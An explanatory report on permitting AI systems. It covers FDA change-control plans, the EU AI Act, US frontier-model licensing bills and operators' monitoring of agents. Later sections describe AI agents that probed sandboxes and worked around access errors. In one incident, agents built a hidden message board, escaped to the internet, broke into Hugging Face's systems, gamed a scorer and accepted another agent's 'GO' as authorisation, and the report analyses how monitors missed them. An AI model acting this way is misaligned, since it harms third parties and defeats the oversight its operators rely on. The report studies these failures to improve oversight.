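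The company selling the head-scan program might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. Its plan could require a test on 400 scans that show bleeding, none of which the company used in training. It could release the new version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate, calculated by Wilson's method, was at least 90%:

- If the program finds 372 of the 400 bleeds (93%), the lower end is 90.1%, so the company may release it.
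- If it finds 368 (92%), the lower end is 88.9%, so the company has to keep the old version.

A real plan would also need a limit on false alarms, because a program could find every bleed by flagging every scan. The FDA approves the criterion beforehand, so the company cannot lower it after a disappointing result.

The plan would not let the company start selling the program as a replacement for radiologists, because that would change the intended use. A company also can't use a series of planned updates to change the standard for later devices. When another company seeks clearance by comparison, it has to compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

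This works best when a company can foresee what will change. The company can plan for a new scanner, but it would struggle to write a useful test for abilities it does not expect the model to gain.

### What the EU will require before sale

The EU's AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk, mainly by what people use them for. These are either stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

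The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Much depends on the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the developer intends, including its context and conditions. The developer states it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Take a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs so that a recruiter can review them. Its developer would have to:

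1. state that purpose and establish that the system is high-risk, as most recruitment software is;
2. identify the risks of using the program as intended, and of any reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. reduce those risks, check the training data, test the program's accuracy and design it so that a person can oversee it;
4. write instructions that give the program's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and explain how to supervise it;
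5. carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements;
6. sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules, and register the system in an EU database.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a busy recruiter might reject everyone below the top 20 without reading their applications, or use the program to choose office staff. The developer cannot dismiss these risks by telling customers not to misuse the program.

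For most stand-alone systems, including this one, the developer does the conformity assessment itself. Systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features need an outside assessor unless the developer has followed recognised standards. For AI inside a product, the assessment follows the law for that product. The 2026 regulation clarifies that high-risk AI does not automatically require an outside assessor if the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on standards instead.

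For most stand-alone AI systems, the EU requires a signed declaration from the developer, which an authority can challenge later, rather than a permit. This self-assessment is cheaper than official approval and avoids a queue of thousands of products. The developer also knows the system better than anyone else, but it has a financial interest in passing its own product, and no official has to agree before the sale.

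A developer that lawfully sells a system before its deadline can also keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A recruitment program for private employers that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years. This exemption spares companies from redesigning products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to release products early and then avoid significant changes, even useful ones.

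### When an operator takes on the developer's duties

An operator of a high-risk system normally has lighter duties than its developer, such as following the instructions and having competent people supervise the system. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, however, it takes on the developer's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
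- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

For example, an employer might buy a general office assistant and set it up to rank job applicants. This new purpose would make the assistant high-risk. The employer would then have to assess the risks, write the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment, even though it did not build the model.

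The original developer must cooperate by providing information and technical access. But it does not have to hand over the documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Without it, the employer might be unable to show that the system complies, in which case the employer could not lawfully use the system to rank applicants.

This rule places responsibility on the organisation that chose the risky use. It works less well if the organisation does not realise it made that choice. A manager who pastes ten job applications into a chatbot and asks for the best three may not think of this as changing the AI system's purpose. It also isn't obvious how much of this use would legally make the employer a developer.

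### How the three systems compare

| | Driverless vehicles in California | Medical devices in the US | High-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | Named vehicle models on stated roads, at stated speeds and times, and in stated weather | A device for its intended use | A system for its intended purpose |
| Who decides | The DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | The FDA | Usually the developer; an outside assessor for some products and biometric systems |
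| Evidence | Test miles, incident records and a safety case | Comparison with an existing device, or evidence of safety and effectiveness | Risk assessment, test results and technical documentation |
| Changes that need fresh approval | New areas, road types, hours or vehicle models; much higher speeds; removal of a listed condition | A major change in intended use, or one that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | A substantial modification, including a new purpose, unless the developer planned and assessed the change at the start |
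| How a company loses approval | The DMV restricts, suspends or revokes the permit | The FDA withdraws approval or orders a recall | An authority orders the developer to correct, withdraw or recall the system |

California gives the regulator the most control over where and when a system operates, while the FDA pays closer attention to changes in the model. A company that updated its software every week would find California's rules easier to work with, but the FDA would be more likely to catch an update that made the system worse.

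### Can a general-purpose system have this kind of permit?

A general-purpose assistant does not fit these rules well, because its developer cannot test it for every use. A car company can test-drive 50,000 miles across the roads and weather it has chosen, but the developer of an agent that answers questions, writes software and manages email has no comparable set of conditions to test.

Because the review depends on a system's stated purpose, a developer can also avoid it by stating the purpose vaguely. The FDA will usually not treat a chatbot as a medical device if the developer sells it as a general assistant and makes no medical claims, even though many people ask it about their symptoms. The EU requires developers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but mostly only for systems that already count as high-risk. A chatbot does not become high-risk just because its developer foresees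 that employers will use it to rank applicants.

The EU has closed this gap for one kind of harm. From 2 December 2026, it bans the sale of systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers other systems if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. A developer therefore cannot avoid the ban by calling its product a general image editor. Lawmakers could treat other serious harms the same way, but they would have to name each harm and decide which precautions were reasonable.

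Regulators can also approve a particular application instead of the model it runs on. The shop's refund agent, for example, has a clear use, conditions that software can check, and results that someone can test. Adding a payment method or raising the limit would clearly be a reason to require new approval. The rules for medical devices and high-risk AI already treat products built on general-purpose models this way.

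However, the company that sells such an application may not control the model. Suppose the head-scan program relied on a general-purpose model that another company updated every month. The seller could follow its change control plan only if it could stay on a fixed version of the model or test each new version before using it on patients' scans. Its contract with the supplier would need to give it the right to do so.

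Approving applications also doesn't solve the problem of an agent that moves freely between tasks. A self-driving car can use its map and position to detect when it is about to leave its permitted area, but an office agent has no equally reliable way to detect when a request to tidy up a spreadsheet has become a decision about whom to dismiss. The operator can restrict the agent to a few tasks, but then loses much of the flexibility that made a general-purpose agent attractive. Without such restrictions, a regulator would have to judge the model by its capabilities, since nobody can list all its uses in advance.

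## Should the most capable models need a government permit?

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for licensing frontier models, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to put public safety at serious risk. Such models can gain dangerous abilities that their developers did not expect. Developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is available, and its abilities spread as others copy or steal it. The paper proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator able to enforce both. One option for enforcement was to require a licence to develop or release a frontier model.

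Governments have since adopted more of the reporting than the licensing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required US developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not approve each model. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier AI safety. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The process Trump created in June 2026 for sharing models with the government before release is also voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

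A US developer needs no licence to train or release a model. The government can still intervene under other laws, as it did in June when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

### Permission beforehand or a power to block

A licensing law keeps a model unavailable until an official approves it, whereas a power to block lets the developer go ahead until an official objects. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff or evidence. If it fails to act, a safe model stays off the market under a licensing law, and a dangerous one can be released under a power to block.

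The five main US proposals fall on both sides of this line:

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | Permission or power to block | Who decides | Standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Work on "advanced" AI; superintelligence is banned outright | Permission to develop, distribute and deploy | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Safety rules the department would write | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
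| FRONTIER Act | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Allowed until blocked | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful breach of an order |
| Senate draft | The most advanced capabilities | Allowed until blocked | The government, subject to challenge in court | Model judged unsafe; details unsettled | Not public |
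| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from the largest developers | Allowed until blocked | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk above set levels of harm | Not public |
| National AI Charter Act | Being an "AI company", which the framework does not define | Permission for the company, and for each high-risk system | Congress or a new charter authority, depending on the company's value | Company demonstrates safety in government tests | Perjury charges for false safety certificates; civil penalties |

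### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled this bill (H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until the new department had written safety rules.

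After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and approval to deploy them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's secretary would have complete access to the laboratories' digital and physical infrastructure and could keep adjusting the definition of "advanced" AI.

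It is unclear how far the permanent ban would reach. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar wrote before the bill was introduced, describes a ban that would include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria in the bill, such as the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, or keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. GPT-6 Astra, which is now on sale, can already break into well-protected systems, so the ban could cover it if one such ability were enough.

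The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to certain people who violate the law recklessly. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the "corporate death penalty" in the sponsors' summary means forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

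### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bipartisan alternative (H.R. 9925). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs. Its duties increase with the developer's size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a model's capabilities, intended uses and risks before or when deploying it.
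- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish its safety rules and pay for an annual audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain a licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously.

The bill licenses the inspectors but not the models. An inspector that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

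A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or cyber weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The secretary can then act as follows:

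1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is present or impending. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can restrict development, deployment or internal use for up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
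4. The secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which requires a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, which it may do only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

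If both sides use all the time allowed, the secretary has five days between the hearing decision and the expiry of the provisional order. This timetable protects developers from an indefinite emergency. But the secretary can choose the hearing officer, and courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order is issued.

An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by making a copy. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. Export controls imposed for other reasons could continue.

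### Three proposals without a bill

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led talks on a Senate bill. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would give the government power to block the release of models judged unsafe. By 14 September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how strong that power should be.

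Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as early and private. The draft uses much the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act but covers only harm caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

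That requirement makes it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. It could also let a dangerous model keep running during the court case, unless the judge can act within hours. Anthropic would be one of the companies covered, so it has an interest in a strict test for government intervention.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would license AI companies much as banks are licensed. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. They would have to renew their charters every 10 years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework and has not been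 introduced as a bill.

### What happens in January 2027

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. Sponsors can reintroduce a bill in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and has to start again in committee. The superintelligence bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The other three proposals have no bills that could expire.

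*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

Democrats will control both houses, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will still need Republican votes for most bills, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, so a mandatory permit is unlikely to become law soon without his support.

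### Harm that cannot be undone

The case for requiring a permit before release is largely that some harms can't be reversed. California could take Cruise's cars off the road after a crash, but nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once outsiders have downloaded them. Officials with the power to block such a model would act too late unless they recognised the danger before its release.

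How much a permit adds depends on how many dangerous releases it would stop that a power to block would miss. Let p be the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe, L the loss, t the share of such releases that a review beforehand would stop, and b the share that a power to block would stop in time. The expected extra benefit of the permit is:

p × (t − b) × L

Suppose p is 0.1%, L is $100 billion, t is 50% and b is 20%. The benefit of the permit is then $30 million per model. If the review delays a useful model by six weeks, and each week costs its users $20 million, the delay costs $120 million and the permit isn't worth it. If p is 1%, the benefit rises to $300 million and the permit is worth it.

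Nobody can reliably estimate how likely a new model is to cause serious harm, so opponents can fairly object that a regulator would be delaying real benefits because of a guess. The best answer is that a few weeks of unnecessary delay does limited harm, whereas a mistaken release could cause permanent losses to people who never used the model. That supports a short review of the few models with the most dangerous abilities, but not an indefinite pause.

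### The developer's conflict of interest

A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to judge it safe enough to sell. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were strong enough. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points to companies' promises to stop if models outgrew their safeguards, and claims that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises.

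This goes too far, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company could have decided otherwise both times, and a permit requirement would let the government refuse even if a company wanted to go ahead.

Independent inspection might address the conflict without giving the government control over releases. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally cautious about new regulation but supports giving outside evaluators access to internal models. He also cites credit rating agencies as a warning, because they gave high grades to many bad securities from the banks that paid them.

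To avoid this, the FRONTIER Act requires inspectors to be independent of the AI industry. An inspector can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. However, the bill gives inspectors immunity from most lawsuits, which weakens their incentive to be careful.

Government officials are not neutral either. Their departments buy these models, and a president could use permits to reward friendly companies. A licensing law would need published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal for refusals as well as emergency orders.

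### Which models need a permit?

A regulator can check fairly easily whether a model exceeds a computing threshold, but computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to produce today, and better methods halve that figure every year. In two years it would take 0.5 × 10²⁶, below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so the law would cover fewer of the dangerous models over time.

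Definitions based on ability describe the danger more directly, but developers may not know whether a model qualifies until they have built it. Lorica raises a similar problem with bans on recursive self-improvement. He asks whether a ban would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or having one run experiments and select the best results.

A licensing law could require developers to submit any model above a computing-power threshold, then use tests of the model's abilities to determine whether it needs a permit. Regulators would need the power to lower the threshold, within limits set by Congress. The superintelligence bill's adjustable definition would keep up with the technology, but it would give one official great power over who may work in the industry.

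### Weak tests and delay

A test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model has none. Jayapal's framework would require companies to demonstrate that a high-risk system is safe, but no available test can show this for every use of a general-purpose model. A regulator would have to refuse almost every permit or accept weaker evidence. If it accepted weaker evidence, the public might still treat a permit as a guarantee of safety.

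Supporters can answer that developers already release models on the same weak evidence. A permit could also depend on things that are easier to inspect, such as whether the weights are secure, access begins with a small group and the developer can shut the model down. The FRONTIER Act's standard for inspectors is whether protection is adequate for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is more realistic than requiring proof of safety, although such benefits and risks are hard to compare.

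Delay can also reduce safety, because a new version may correct a dangerous fault or help hospitals find security flaws before attackers do. Lorica considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. Regulators could limit delays with firm deadlines and advance approval of routine updates, as the FDA does for medical devices. A missed deadline shouldn't lead to automatic approval, though, because developers could then release any model that an understaffed agency didn't block in time.

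### Large firms and foreign developers

Complying with a permit requirement can cost small developers about as much as large ones. If an application costs $20 million, that is 0.2% of a $10 billion development budget but 20% of a $100 million one, so a permit could protect the companies that already lead the market. A pause on advanced development could also protect them if it stops their rivals from catching up.

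Exempting small developers answers much of this objection, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for the very largest. But a small company can still build a dangerous model, particularly if it starts from someone else's. It is easier to justify exempting small companies from paperwork than from tests of the most dangerous abilities. Jayapal would instead bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. That might help competition, but it would not make any particular model safer.

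A US permit requirement would also not restrict what foreign developers train abroad. If US companies slowed down while Chinese companies continued, the most capable models might come from a country that has different safeguards and is less willing to share information. The United States could require permits for foreign models sold there, just as California's vehicle permits apply wherever a company is based. But it could not easily control models that people download or that a foreign government uses at home.

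The superintelligence bill would therefore direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers got around such controls by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to address this loophole. Foreign competition is a good reason to keep reviews short and seek agreements with other countries, but a weaker reason to have no review, since a dangerous US model can also harm people in the United States.

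### What a release permit would miss

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release or outside ordinary use. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents and by Claude models happened during evaluations, and MeriTalk reports that third parties ran the environments in three of the Claude cases. A Meta model hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. A permit required only for offering a model to customers would not have covered these activities.

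The legal definition of "deploy" could widen this gap. The FRONTIER Act's definition excludes giving a model to another organisation primarily for development or evaluation. The bill avoids part of the problem because its emergency orders can also cover development and internal use. A permit law that used the same definition without also covering those activities would leave out evaluations like those in the three Claude cases.

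An emergency power can also apply too late. An attack on one company may show that a model has escaped control but not that there is an imminent risk of more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories had caused harm on that scale. The secretary could treat a break-in as a warning of something worse, but would still have to justify that prediction.

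Lorica discusses proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a laboratory uses a model in its internal research, but doubts that this would reveal the risks of giving the model access to research tools and training systems. A chatbot that drafts emails safely may behave differently when it can edit the code used to train its successor.

A permit meant to prevent such incidents would therefore have to be required before large training runs and before internal use with powerful tools. Inspectors have no finished model to test when training starts, so they would have to check whether the training environment has live internet access, how many barriers separate it from other systems, and who is watching for unauthorised activity. They could do this without first deciding what counts as superintelligence. Lorica regards training security as the least controversial area for regulation.

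## How do operators check that a system stays within its permit?

Operators test a system, give it limited access, log what it does, compare the log with the permit and correct what went wrong. Testing alone is not enough, because a system can complete hundreds of test runs without a breach and still commit thousands of breaches in wide use. The later steps depend on people acting on the logs and alerts. OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools detected warning signs several times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and each time the company let its evaluations continue or restart.

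### The monitoring cycle

For the shop's refund agent, which may send up to £50 per order without approval, the cycle could look like this:

1. The shop tests the agent on copies of past cases, including some in which the agent should refuse a refund.
2. It starts with limited access. For the first month the agent only drafts refunds, and for the second it may send up to £10.
3. The gateway and the payment service each log every refund.
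4. Staff compare the logs with the permit. They examine every request that the gateway denied and a random sample of those it allowed.
5. If they find a breach, they stop the agent, preserve the logs and work out which control failed.
6. They revise the permit. They also do this when an allowed action turns out badly, as with the customer who received her money twice for a broken lamp.
7. They test the agent again, and repeat the tests whenever the model, its tools or its instructions change.

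Starting with a low limit reduces the cost of faults that the tests missed. Twenty wrong refunds cost at most £200 under the £10 limit and £1,000 under the £50 limit. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand gave similar advice in May 2026. They told organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to keep reassessing the risks, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

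The log has to come from systems that the agent cannot alter. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber warns that an agent may report success after deleting data or bypassing a control. He advises checking outcomes against system logs instead of the agent's summary. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises ten principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for managing agents' identities, one of which is a tamper-evident record. It also helps to compare the log with a second record. If the payment service lists 41 refunds and the gateway lists 40, the agent may have found another way to send money.

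Someone also has to read the log. If ten of the month's refunds were improper and staff reviewed a random 10% of all refunds, they would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Operators have no settled method for this work. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems after release, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

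### A model that OpenAI withdrew and redeployed

IT Brief UK reports that an internal OpenAI model, which could work on open-ended problems for long periods, kept probing its environment after it met a restriction during a limited internal rollout. Earlier systems tended to stop. OpenAI halted access, studied the failures, turned them into new tests, retrained the model and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. It then restored access on a restricted basis.

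OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which resembles what happened in Summer Yue's inbox. Its new monitor therefore reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. If the model appears to be bypassing a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

Sometimes operators need to change a system's instructions. IT Brief Australia describes a coding agent at OpenAI that received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before finding an approach that complied. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

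### What 300 clean runs prove

The 3/n rule, which also limits what Astra's tests and California's test miles can show, follows from a short calculation. If an agent's true breach rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

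If a system completes n independent test runs without a breach, the 95% upper confidence bound on its breach rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (about 2.996) rounded up. After 300 runs without a breach, the bound is 1%. A breach rate of 1% would mean 10,000 breaches in a million comparable tasks.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches this allows in a million comparable tasks |
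|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The actual breach rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. One breach in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent. If an operator runs 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent behaves the same way every time it repeats a task, the 300 runs provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound on the breach rate is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the operator recognises every breach. If the check catches only half of them, the bound after 300 apparently clean runs is 2%.

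A clean test result is weaker evidence when the operator has tested several versions of a system. An agent with a true breach rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without a breach. If an operator tests ten versions, each with that same breach rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The operator should therefore record failed attempts and confirm any pass by testing that version on new tasks.

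### Why changed conditions weaken the bound

The bound applies only to tasks and conditions like those in the test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and framework of a public product instead of the lighter ones OpenAI uses for research.

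A difference of that size can make a test with no breaches misleading. Suppose an agent breaches its permit in 0.01% of runs with the public product's instructions and in 1% without them. With the instructions, it would have a 97% chance of completing 300 test runs without a breach. If the operator then removed the instructions without changing the model, the agent would breach its permit about 10,000 times in a million tasks.

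Harder tasks can have a similar effect. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorised message board they used during the incident. A trial run on the other 700 tasks would have revealed much less of the problem. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason more.

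An operator needs to retest an agent after changing its model or instructions, adding a tool, allowing longer sessions or connecting it to other agents. The tests should include tasks that the agent cannot complete within its permit, because those tasks give the agent the strongest reason to exceed it.

### What OpenAI's agents were permitted to do, and what they did

The Hugging Face incident arose during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident did not affect customer data or the company's products.

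Each agent had permission to attack the software in its assigned task. It worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could install software packages through an internal service. It had no permission to use the internet, attack other systems or work with agents on other tasks.

Many agents could reach the same package service, and they used it to leave notes for one another, which grew into a message board. They then exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet, where they looked for answers to their tasks. Some found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. Using these credentials and further flaws, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

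OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour over six days. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research group that evaluates AI models. The third investigator, Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents used the board. The agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheated answers.

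That later work was pointless because OpenAI's internal version of the scorer did not check how an agent obtained its answer. The agents had read that the public version did, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for a score they could already have had.

Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their scope. One paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. An agent that accepts approval from any source can therefore get it from another agent that has no authority to approve anything. OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust such instructions.

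### Which checks failed

The sandbox failed first, because its package service gave agents a route to the internet. A second check was missing altogether. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company's staff and security tools still noticed signs of trouble on several occasions:

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
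|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected unusual network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
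| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked its agents to the break-in |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. A tool detected the activity on 27 June, and responders found the message board. They saw a breach of the permit but treated it as tolerable in the evaluation. Zack Korman, who runs the security firm Embroidery, therefore overstated the technical failure when he told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this".

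The restart on 7 July was the most damaging mistake. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the people leading the response did not understand that agents had been cooperating across tasks. On 8 July the agents found new ways to reach the internet and rebuilt their board.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company had improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of breach. Staff had also let the evaluation continue after earlier alerts.

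### What OpenAI changed

Besides pausing some training, OpenAI made several lasting changes to its checks:

- Risky code from a model must run in isolated virtual machines, with separate network controls around the machine and the wider cluster.
- Monitors must read the reasoning of any model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in Astra's class, this covers all use of tools.
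- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- New rules specify when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.
- Training rewards models for asking or stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

The 30-minute rule may matter most because staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed one to stop it. If false alarms are common, the rule will waste a lot of time, and staff who face dozens of them may start dismissing alerts as quickly as users approve permission requests.

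Monitoring also takes computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A smaller operator might accept that increase for an agent that moves money but not for one that sorts photographs.

### METR's audit of OpenAI's monitoring

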